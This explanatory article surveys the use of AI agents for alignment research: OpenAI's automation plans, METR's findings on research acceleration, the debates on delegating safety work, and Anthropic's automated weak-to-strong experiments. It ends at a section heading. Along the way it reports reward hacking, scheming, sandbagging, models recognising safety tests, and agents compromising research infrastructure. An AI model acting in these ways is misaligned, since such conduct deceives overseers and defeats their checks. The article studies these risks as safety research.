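# Using AI to do AI safety research, and the standards for text written with AI

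## Background: AI as a safety researcher and as a writer

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Part of it deals with misuse, such as a criminal asking a chatbot for help with a cyberattack. Another part, alignment research, tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers build tests that provoke bad behaviour, look inside AI models for its causes, and change the training to remove it. The field is small. According to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer, about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did by 2025.

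These researchers now hand a growing share of their work to AI. They use large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. On its own, an LLM only returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program that runs each command the model writes and adds the result to the model's input, after which the model writes the next command. Such an agent can work unattended for hours, searching the literature, writing code, running experiments, fixing errors and drafting a report on the results.

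Using AI to do AI safety research has started disputes over whether people should trust AI systems with work meant to make AI trustworthy, and over what readers may demand of text that an LLM helped write.

### Degrees of assistance

How much the AI contributes varies a great deal, and one small study can show the range. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot flatters its users by agreeing with them when they are wrong. The researcher asks it each of 500 factual questions twice, once plainly and once with the user saying they believe a wrong answer. The chatbot gets 400 right when asked plainly, but abandons 60 of those correct answers when the user gives a wrong one. Its flattery rate is then 60 out of 400, or 15%.

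With the least assistance, the researcher does all of this alone and asks an LLM only to correct the grammar of the finished paper. The claims stay the same unless a correction changes "may" to "does" and the researcher misses it.

Drafting is a larger step, in which the researcher hands over notes and a table of results, and the LLM writes the introduction, the survey of earlier work and the discussion. The paper now contains sentences that no person has thought through. One may overgeneralize the 15% figure to all chatbots. Another may cite a work that the LLM invented, which is called a hallucinated reference.

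When the AI writes the code, it affects the evidence as well as the text. A few lines of that code determine which replies count as giving in across all 500 questions, including replies that are hard to classify, such as "You could be right, though most atlases say Canberra". A researcher who never reads those lines does not know exactly what the 15% measures.

An agent that also runs the experiments makes more of the decisions, such as how often to repeat each question and whether to rerun a test that gave an odd result. If it chooses the research question too, it may study flattery about facts, because facts are easy to score, and leave out flattery about a user's poems or business plans. The AI can also interpret the results, judging whether 15% is a lot, whether the training caused it, and whether the company should release the chatbot.

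AI-assisted research covers this whole range. The far end is the automated alignment researcher (AAR), an agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction. Projects do not move through the degrees in order, though. A researcher might let an agent run everything and still write each word of the paper by hand. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into similar stages and expect that human work could shift towards verifying that the AI designed and ran the experiments correctly as it takes over more of these stages.

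The difficulty of that verification depends on the task. Counting changed answers to questions with known answers is a crisp task, meaning that it has clear criteria for success. Deciding whether the chatbot's flattery is dangerous is a fuzzy task, because it has no such criteria and experts may disagree about the result.

Even on a well-defined task, an agent can raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent told to lower a chatbot's flattery rate might train it to contradict every user. The rate would fall to zero, but the chatbot would be no more honest than before. A held-out test can expose this. The researcher withholds some questions from the agent during development, ideally including some where the user is right, and uses them only at the end to see whether the improvement generalises.

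Scheming is a worse problem, because it can defeat the held-out test as well. A scheming AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, for instance by behaving well only when it detects a test. Either the chatbot under study or the agent studying it could be scheming. A single flattery rate is therefore not enough evidence to call a chatbot safe. That requires an overall safety assessment, an extremely fuzzy task that involves judging from many pieces of evidence how likely a system is to be dangerously misaligned.

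### The plan to automate alignment research

In August 2022, OpenAI adopted an official plan to delegate alignment research to AI. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very difficult. They proposed instead to build and align a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people can. OpenAI would train models on human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate other models' work, and then train models to do the research.

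The plan assumed that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, so researchers could become reviewers. There was little evidence for this. In one experiment, people found 50% more flaws in summaries of text when a model supplied critical comments, but judging a summary is very different from judging a research programme. Leike, Schulman and Wu acknowledged that the plan could fail because the least capable model able to help might already be too dangerous to use unless someone had aligned it first.

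In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to pursue the idea, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was promised a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then and was given four years. Its stated goal, quoted in Transformer, was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Leike and Sutskever reasoned that existing methods relied on people supervising AI, and that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

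Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to products and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team, which had lasted ten months, and moved its members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team. Transformer reports that he still holds the view behind the team's plan, that building a trustworthy model that matches human alignment researchers is a "much easier" problem than aligning superhuman AI directly. Anthropic has since tested agents on alignment problems that the company chose.

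In the summer of 2025, the tools for this work still looked weak. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published around the launch of GPT-5, reported that Ege Erdil, co-founder of a startup working on automating software engineering, thought models were very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering alone. On a set of research tasks designed by the nonprofit METR, models beat human experts over the first two hours and then fell behind.

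That picture is out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still directed the work. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. In a project like the flattery study, OpenAI's agents would write the code and run the experiments, and people would mostly choose the question and judge the value of the answer.

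The abilities are uneven within those limits. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI figures from November showing that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model.

OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also serve as an alignment researcher. It also admits that it does not know how to safely reach recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same. In July 2026, it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down part of its training system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI companies should pursue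 recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also expects research to be automated, and in 2025 he estimated that this was a few years away, as Chan and colleagues note.

### The pace in late 2026

The best outside evidence on how fast this is moving comes from one company. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that the rate of improvement had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), a report for the Associated Press, quotes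 METR as saying that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before it.

METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute (the computing power used for training) as the explanation for the current acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

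The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Lorica notes that METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other laboratories. METR's staff disagreed among themselves on some points. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check part of the conclusion.

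Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a far bigger change in researchers' own working speed. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted text.) A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If both normally grow at the same rate, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, the methods must improve three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

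Better methods come in turn from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so speeding up progress two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. In informal self-reports, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times. The two figures are close, but it would be unwise to rely on either, because the equal weighting is a simplifying assumption and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

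None of this measures safety research. METR cautioned that the acceleration might be confined to well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade, and much of alignment research is not like that. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure. If a system hides its misbehaviour, researchers cannot easily tell whether a new technique has made it safer or only better at hiding it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's review of public models, reports that capabilities are improving quickly and also becoming difficult to measure.

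### The authorship decisions of 2023

Scientific journals began ruling out AI authors within two months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By mid-January 2023, reporters at *Nature* had found at least four papers and preprints that listed ChatGPT as an author. On January 24, a *Nature* editorial announced that the journal and its sister journals at Springer Nature would not accept an LLM as an author, and that researchers who used one should say so in the paper. Two days later, Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, announced the same rule on authorship in an editorial titled "ChatGPT is fun, but not an author". He also banned text generated by such tools, but *Science* lifted that ban in November 2023 for authors who disclose what they used. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, ruled out AI authors in February 2023, and the International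 Committee of Medical Journal Editors did so in May.

The medical editors' existing definition of an author helps explain the speed. An author must contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise it, approve the final version, and agree to answer for the accuracy and integrity of the whole. An LLM that designed the flattery study and drafted the paper might meet the first two requirements, but it could not answer for the work, because no university can investigate it and it has no reputation to lose. The journals had tied authorship to responsibility, which left open how much of the work an AI may do so long as a person answers for it.

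### Where research and writing meet

OpenAI sorts its agents' work into six phases of AI research drawn up by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The list includes writing because it is part of research, and the same AI systems now do some of the work in each phase. In the flattery study, a single agent could write the scoring code, run the 500 questions and draft the paragraph that reports the 15% figure. If the code contains a mistake, the paragraph will report the wrong figure even if it is well written.

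Readers have long treated clear, careful prose as a sign of careful work, because both used to take effort. An author can now get such prose from an LLM with almost no effort, whether or not anyone ran the experiment carefully. This is why people complain about slop, which is work that looks competent but has little value or that nobody has checked.

The problem is acute in AI safety because people outside a laboratory learn about its models mainly from documents. For example, the reviewers in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) saw Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, a private version, and other internal data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and they judged that the public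 text understated how much AI was accelerating research. Readers with only the public text had little way to discover this. A document can misrepresent the evidence in this way whether a person or an AI writes it, but if an AI produced both the document and the evidence, the named authors may not know about the discrepancy either.

Journals and forums have since adopted standards meant to give readers a better basis for judgment than style. They may ask for provenance (a record of who or what produced an idea, result or passage), disclosure (an author's statement of whether and how AI was used) or vouching (a named person taking responsibility for every claim, whoever or whatever drafted it). An author can disclose that an LLM wrote the whole discussion of the flattery study without having checked any of it, or check every line without disclosing that an LLM wrote it. Publications differ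 in which of these omissions they consider more serious, and LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears, has its own rules.

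## Arguments for and against giving safety research to AI

People who take the dangers of AI seriously disagree about whether to give safety research to AI, largely because of what they expect from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet, but the leading companies are trying to build one. A safety researcher who thinks these companies may soon succeed has to ask who can do the necessary safety work in time.

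### The case for delegation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the case in *AI for AI safety* (2025), which describes two feedback loops. The first is recursive self-improvement. In the second, AI systems that people can already use safely do research that makes the next ones safe to use. Carlsmith's fear is that the first loop will run at machine speed while the second waits for people. His argument has four premises:

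- Making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult research.
- AI will do more and more of the research that makes AI capable, which leaves little time.
- Human safety researchers are too few and too slow to finish the work in that time.
- Companies and governments will probably not hold capabilities back for long enough to make up the difference.

He concludes that safety researchers should try very hard to get AI to do the work.

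METR's findings at Anthropic make the second premise look stronger than it did when Carlsmith wrote. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 (Lermen, 2026, *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*). The third premise is hard to deny for a field with several hundred full-time researchers. The fourth is a guess about politics. Carlsmith thinks slowing down is extremely important even if delegation works, but he would put "a large burden of proof" on any strategy that relies only on slowing down or on human researchers.

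Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) that preparation cannot wait. He rejects the simple plan of building an AI as good as a top researcher and telling it to "solve alignment". Nobody would have reason to trust that AI, the instruction is too vague, and people could not tell a good plan from a bad one unless they had already worked out how to judge it. Some of the necessary work is also slow however clever the AI is. Improving physical security, changing a company's habits, and persuading its leaders to give scarce computing power to safety can all take months or years.

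Hobbhahn's proposal starts with what he calls pipeline automation, in which AI carries out procedures that people designed. Anthropic showed in 2022 that LLMs could write large sets of test questions, and Hobbhahn wants agents to build complex simulated environments for testing as well. Other agents would attack models to expose their weaknesses, or label the features that researchers find inside them. A laboratory would prepare these procedures before a new model arrived. Staff would first check that the model was not sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, and that it was fit to monitor other models. They would then use it to run the procedures, so that each model helped make its successor safer.

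In research automation, the AI also supplies the ideas, and in April 2025 Hobbhahn was much more sceptical that existing models could do that. He expected AI to progress from well-scoped half-hour projects with mostly useless ideas to months of independent work with ideas as good as a top researcher's. OpenAI's automated research intern has since advanced far along that range in project length, but less far in independence.

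### Three ways of judging research

In his next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith adopts a more exact goal from Leike, which is to build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could build the MVP too. They might also be able to build only the MVP, and then need its help to build the superintelligence. Using an MVP would not require people to give up control, since they could keep checking its work and intervene when they found a problem.

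How well people could check AI's safety research depends on the kind of research, and Carlsmith distinguishes three. In number-go-up research, which includes much capability research, success means improving a clear, quantitative metric. In normal science, evaluators ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, or whether the mathematics is correct. Conceptual research has no decisive experiments or proofs, so people can evaluate it only by thinking about it. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate.

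The flattery study from the previous section could involve all of these. Lowering the chatbot's 15% flattery rate is a number-go-up task. Testing whether the chatbot gives in because its training rewarded agreement is normal science, since a researcher can change the training and observe the result. It is largely a conceptual question whether a system that is honest while weaker than people would stay honest once it could outwit them, because nobody can yet run that experiment.

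Carlsmith expects conceptual alignment work to be the hardest to automate safely, because people have a poor record of agreeing on which conceptual work is good. If experts cannot agree, they cannot train an AI reliably on their verdicts or notice when it goes wrong. AI can help people evaluate AI's work, an approach called scalable oversight, but it may have limits. Carlsmith finds it hard to imagine it letting average workers from an online piecework site evaluate new research in string theory.

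Researchers can also evaluate the AI instead of its output. They test how it behaves on tasks they can check, look at its internal workings, and infer how it will behave on tasks they cannot check. Carlsmith thinks this could be very powerful with an AI that is not scheming. A scheming AI would ruin the inference by working honestly only where people could catch it cheating.

Carlsmith proposes that AI first automate the normal science that makes up much of alignment research. Some of this work would improve methods for evaluating research and detecting scheming, which would make it safer to automate the conceptual part. This order makes sense if experiments on today's systems teach people something about far more capable ones, but several critics doubt that they do. Carlsmith also takes more mundane failures seriously. Alignment is a young field with few good examples for an AI to learn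 from, and a company might build a minimal automated researcher and then give it too little time or computing power. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a later essay on how the plan could fail, warns that early successes might leave little margin for error if things suddenly went wrong.

### Whether a trustworthy AI must come first

The best-known objection to giving safety research to AI is that the plan is circular. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make this objection in material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a critical review, quotes a passage that describes proposed solutions to alignment as involving "understanding a lot more about intelligence and how to craft it". Human scientists have made little progress on that in seventy years. Yudkowsky and Soares think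 an AI capable enough to succeed where they failed would be too capable to trust.

In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI explains why it expects superintelligent AI to have the wrong goals. Developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part. Training rewards behaviour that developers can observe, and a system can behave well in training without having the goals they intended. MIRI also expects many of the problems of superintelligence to be absent from weaker, safer systems, so developers would have to solve them on the first critical try. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction at over 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

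One objection is that only a very capable AI could solve alignment, but such an AI would be dangerous if it had the wrong goals, and nobody knows how to give it the right ones. If so, people would have to solve alignment before they could safely ask AI for help with it.

Defenders of delegation reject the first premise because they think AI systems no more capable than good human researchers could make progress if enough copies worked fast enough. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, describes developers creating agents comparable to the most trustworthy and competent people alive and directing them to solve the remaining problems. Each generation would only have to align a slightly more capable successor, so none would have to make the whole jump to superintelligence. Hobbhahn hopes people could monitor and control each of many thousands of copies,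 because each would be only about as capable as one human researcher.

The reply depends on what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI can radically improve safety but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He admits that this range may not exist, or that companies may pass through it too quickly to use it. The AI systems in it might also be scheming and withhold their best work. Carlsmith sees some hope that scheming will not arise by default, or that researchers will detect and prevent it. The remaining option is to extract good research from scheming AI systems, which he finds "quite scary".

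When each generation of AI helps make the next one safe, it also has to pass on its trustworthiness intact. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has seen good behaviour fail to carry over from one task to another. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded on June 29, 2026, he described Sparrow, a chatbot his team at Google DeepMind had trained in about 2022, mainly to answer factual questions. Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions without racism, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems.

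Sparrow was weak by current standards, and Irving accepts that generalisation may improve as models do. But he does not want to rely on this, especially when AI becomes more capable than the people supervising it. His example shows that a model's good behaviour can fail to extend beyond its training, though it does not show how often this would happen in a human-level research agent.

The circularity objection is very strong against asking an unaligned superintelligence for help. It is weaker against using many human-level agents, because people might be able to check and contain them. How much weaker depends on how much safety research these agents could do before finishing it required a more dangerous system.

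### The work of assurance

Even if the agents are not scheming and produce a promising safety method, someone has to establish that it works. In *Automation collapse*, Irving, Korbak and Hilton (2024) argue that people would still do most of that verification.

One classification divides the automation of safety research into several levels. At level 1, people write the safety method and AI fills in details, for instance by labelling the parts of a neural network. At level 2, AI invents the method and people check it by looking at the results of experiments. At level 3, people also check the AI's reasoning about why the method should work. The classification excludes a further level, at which people simply trust the AI to know when it is right.

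They claim that level 2 collapses into level 1. Suppose an agent invents a new way to train chatbots not to flatter, which the researchers do not understand. The researchers test the resulting chatbot on held-out questions and find a flattery rate of 1%. This result is reassuring only if the test would have caught a chatbot that had learned to flatter in some subtler way. To be confident that it would, they need an argument covering the agent, the environment in which it worked and the test itself. Once they have such an argument, they have in effect written a safety method of their own, with the AI filling in the details. The AI has saved them the search for a training method, but they still have to do the assurance work.

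A commenter on the post argued more generally that people can learn whether a process is safe by examining its specification or by running it and observing its output. Either way, they need an argument for why that evidence is enough.

Before researchers start automating safety research, Irving, Korbak and Hilton want them to try to write a safety case, a structured argument that the whole arrangement would catch an unsafe result. They also suggest looking for a version with less automation. A weaker AI in a more restricted environment would be easier to analyse and contain, possibly cheaper, and less likely to be misaligned.

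Level 3 avoids the collapse but demands more of the human readers. Irving recalled in the 80,000 Hours interview that Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know them. The dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated, false argument whose flaw neither debater could find. The honest debater could only say that something was wrong somewhere. An AI's explanation of its own safety method might be just as hard to fault, even if the AI did not intend to deceive anyone.

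The collapse argument leaves a good deal of room for delegation. A level 2 scheme might still produce much faster progress, and the post asks only that it get the scrutiny a human-written scheme would get. Agents could also run many of the experiments that a safety case needs. The post does not settle a fair question from commenters about why level 3 does not collapse in the same way. A person who accepts an AI's argument also needs some reason to think that their acceptance is good evidence.

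Companies have begun to move up these levels. Transformer placed the uses of AI it described, such as monitoring other models, at level 1, and warned that companies racing each other might find that level too slow. Anthropic has since run agents that propose and test their own ideas, which is closer to level 2.

### Faster capabilities, slower alignment

Carlsmith's case depends on AI speeding up safety research enough to keep pace with capability research. Simon Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research more, because AI systems improve fastest on work that a computer can score.

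Capability research has many tests that produce numerical scores. Lermen points to SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, on which the best models went from around 20% at its release in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. An automated researcher can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that raise the score. Honesty and corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, are much harder to score. Researchers still disagree about how to define some of these properties.

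Models can also recognise safety tests. In about 1% of transcripts from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model's output mentioned that it was being evaluated, but probes of its internal activity detected this awareness in 29%. Suppressing the internal representation of being evaluated made the model misbehave somewhat more often. A good score on an alignment test may therefore partly reflect how well the model recognises tests.

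If Lermen is right, delegating safety research to AI could speed it up and still leave people less safe. Suppose automation makes capability research four times as fast and alignment research twice as fast. After one year, alignment researchers will have done what used to take two years, but they will face systems that used to take four years to develop.

The gap between AI capability and safety research could also widen over time. In Lermen's simplest model, an AI's research capability C grows at a rate proportional to itself (dC/dt = kC), so it rises exponentially as C₀eᵏᵗ. If safety research also grew exponentially, but at a lower rate s, the ratio of capability to safety research would grow as e⁽ᵏ⁻ˢ⁾ᵗ. The model assumes that slow experiments, limited data, hardware shortages and diminishing returns do not hold back this growth, though Lermen acknowledges that other researchers expect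 them to.

Giving safety research to AI also makes the work harder to oversee. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI agents would produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Only AI could review that much text, and alignment research has yet to produce a reliable AI reviewer.

Irving adds that developers who make an error in capability research get a weak model, which they eventually notice and fix, but they may not get a second attempt if they make an error in aligning a superintelligence. He asked listeners to imagine that both kinds of work fail 20% of the time. Developers would lose a generation of models with each capability failure, but a single alignment failure could end with the AI taking over.

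Carlsmith partly answers Lermen. Plenty of valuable work outside AI safety is hard to score, so companies that want to automate it will have to get better at evaluating AI's output, and alignment researchers can use what they learn. But Carlsmith concedes that these improvements might come too late, and that mistakes in other fields may matter less.

Irving thinks at least one part of alignment research may be easy to automate. Computers can check mathematical proofs, so AI can make fast progress on theory, and he has co-founded a research organisation called Resolution that relies heavily on this approach. But a checked proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Someone still has to decide whether the assumptions describe real AI systems, and Irving considers finding the right definitions the creative part of the work.

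Lermen's asymmetry, if real, is a better reason to restrain automated capability research than to stop using AI for safety research. If safety researchers stopped using AI, capability researchers would carry on, and the gap would grow faster. Others share Lermen's worry about automated research. In interviews he cites, 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

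### Help that spills over

Another objection is that an AI able to do safety research can usually do capability research too, since both involve writing code, training models and interpreting experiments. A company that builds such an AI will face commercial pressure to use it for both. An effort to make AI safer could then speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. *Automation collapse* gives this overlap as a reason to have a confident argument for safety before the acceleration starts, and Carlsmith lists it among his practical concerns, along with complacency.

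The usual reply is that companies will build general research agents anyway because they are valuable, so safety researchers add little to capabilities by using them and would give up the benefits without preventing the harm if they refused. Hobbhahn also proposes ways to "maintain a lead for the defense", such as using each new system for safety work first, or giving early access to teams working on safety research and on defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. He thinks some safety tasks need only narrow skills, so an agent that is very good at building safety tests might arrive at least one generation before one that can automate AI research as a whole.

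This reply is persuasive about using existing agents, but less so about building new tools for them. Hobbhahn notes that, with slight modifications, the agents that build tests could also build environments for alignment training. A company could presumably adapt them to train capabilities too. Irving expects AI's growing skill at producing training data and environments to be one of the main routes to superintelligence. A safety team that automates building test environments may therefore be working on something its colleagues in capabilities research badly want.

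Priority access also depends on the company keeping its word, and a promise to use a new model for safety research during its first month is easy to break when a competitor has just released a better one. The spillover objection is therefore strongest against safety projects that would improve general research agents, and weakest against those that apply existing agents to tasks with little other use, such as looking for signs of scheming in a particular model.

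### Waiting to build superintelligence

All these objections are weaker if nobody is about to build superintelligence. Some researchers therefore think it is better to wait and keep automated safety research as a backup.

Irving is one of those who want to slow down. 80,000 Hours asked him when the right time would be, and he answered "Now", adding that a careful analysis would probably put it some way in the past. He expects superintelligence within about two to three years, though he hopes he is wrong. He thinks the companies' alignment plans could work but knows of no strong argument that they will keep working once AI passes human ability.

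Irving would like governments to do several things at once. Any country can build defences against cyberattacks and biological threats without waiting for others. Governments could also arrange a pause of at least a few months shortly before a company trains an especially dangerous model, or negotiate a longer slowdown by treaty. A pause would give developers time to use safer training methods, even ones two to ten times slower, which they can hardly do in a race. He thinks the economic cost would be bearable because businesses have barely begun to use the models they already have. He also thinks the agreement of fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, might be enough.

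Irving does not expect a slowdown to stop progress, so he also wants safety research to go faster. Resolution plans to spend heavily on computing power and AI agents for its research on alignment theory. Someone can consistently support both a slowdown and automated safety research, since a pause would give automated researchers more time and their results might show whether the pause needed to continue.

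An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, said that using minimally aligned AI for alignment research was probably the closest thing to a plausible plan, but that it "should be Plan B or Plan E".

MIRI goes much further than Irving and wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its leaders, as Carlsmith understands them, doubt that either AI or ordinary human researchers can do enough. They would wait for people with enhanced abilities, and the wait would probably be long and require a sustained global pause.

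The main objection to waiting is that it may not happen. Companies and countries that distrust one another would have to agree, and Irving accepts that no scheme would affect them all equally. People also disagree about when to pause. Carlsmith suggests that if the world can sustain only a short pause, it might do best to save it until AI can make good use of the extra time. But he acknowledges that practice at slowing down early could make it easier to do so again, and that people have good reason to doubt a company that races toward danger while promising to slow down at the last moment.

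### Common ground and open questions

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Leike, whose plan started much of this work, says in Transformer's article *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI, also expect the hardest problems to come with systems smarter than people. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by an alignment researcher, argues that today's alignment is not good enough for AI to take over the research, and lists dishonesty and reward hacking among the unsolved problems. Carlsmith and Hobbhahn do not propose an immediate handover either. Even agreement that an AI is not scheming would not settle the matter, because its research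 could still contain errors that nobody detects, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2026) argues.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how hard people think alignment is, which *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* identifies as a major reason experts differ so widely. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a diagram with five levels of difficulty, comparing one to inventing the steam engine and another to the Apollo programme. If alignment resembles the Apollo programme, which cost about $200 billion in today's money, a huge supply of competent AI labour could be decisive. If it needs a rare conceptual breakthrough, thousands of competent agents might do a great deal of useful work without finding it.

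People also disagree about whether good behaviour in today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. Irving says that he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued about this in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei thought that developers could train a model on good behaviour, scale it up, and expect that behaviour to generalise. Irving expected a sudden shift somewhere above human level, where none of the existing data would apply. Experiments on current models can make either view more or less plausible, but no one has yet been able to test either view on a superintelligence.

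The width of Carlsmith's sweet spot is also unknown, as is how long companies would spend in it. Both depend partly on choices, because better security would widen it and a slowdown would make it last longer.

In the near term, researchers could measure how much AI speeds up safety work compared with capability work. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered only capabilities. A fair comparison would need to count conceptual research and the time people spend checking results, since an agent that finishes a study in a day saves little time if experts then need a month to find out whether the results are right.

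## What automated alignment researchers have done

The most detailed evidence about automated alignment researchers comes from two experiments that Anthropic published in April and August 2026. In both, Claude agents proposed training methods, wrote the code, ran it, and used the scores to decide what to try next. People chose the problems and built the tests. They picked well-defined tasks so that a program could score each attempt.

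### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. It is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than themselves, with a weak AI model standing in for the people and a stronger model for the superhuman AI. The weak model labels a set of training examples, getting many wrong, and the strong model trains on those labels. If the strong model just copies the weak one, it learns the mistakes too. The agents have to find a training method that makes the strong model perform better than the weak one.

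In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher had about half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the student had four billion. Wen and colleagues measured success by performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak teacher score) / (fully supervised score − weak teacher score)

The fully supervised score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 65% using only the teacher's labels has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

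Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, took over, each working in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which the researchers had removed the correct labels. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, copy one another's code, and submit predictions to a remote server that returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours in total, their best method reached 0.97. In the example above, that would put the student at 79.4%. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

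Many of the methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them with smaller adjustments, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another reached 0.75 by keeping only the examples whose labels fitted the student's own internal representation of the data, for instance because similar examples had the same label. Wen and colleagues describe this idea as alien, and they had expected several of the successful directions to fail.

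The set-up made a large difference to the results. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these different starting points, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), all the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. The agents also did worse with a fixed workflow. When they could choose their own steps, they would try an idea in a test that used little compute before starting a full training run.

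The human baseline was modest because two people spent a week tuning four known methods, while the agents had 800 hours to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods. The best score on such data is usually partly luck, so the 0.97 is probably a little too high. Tests on other tasks and models are better evidence of what the agents found.

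### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

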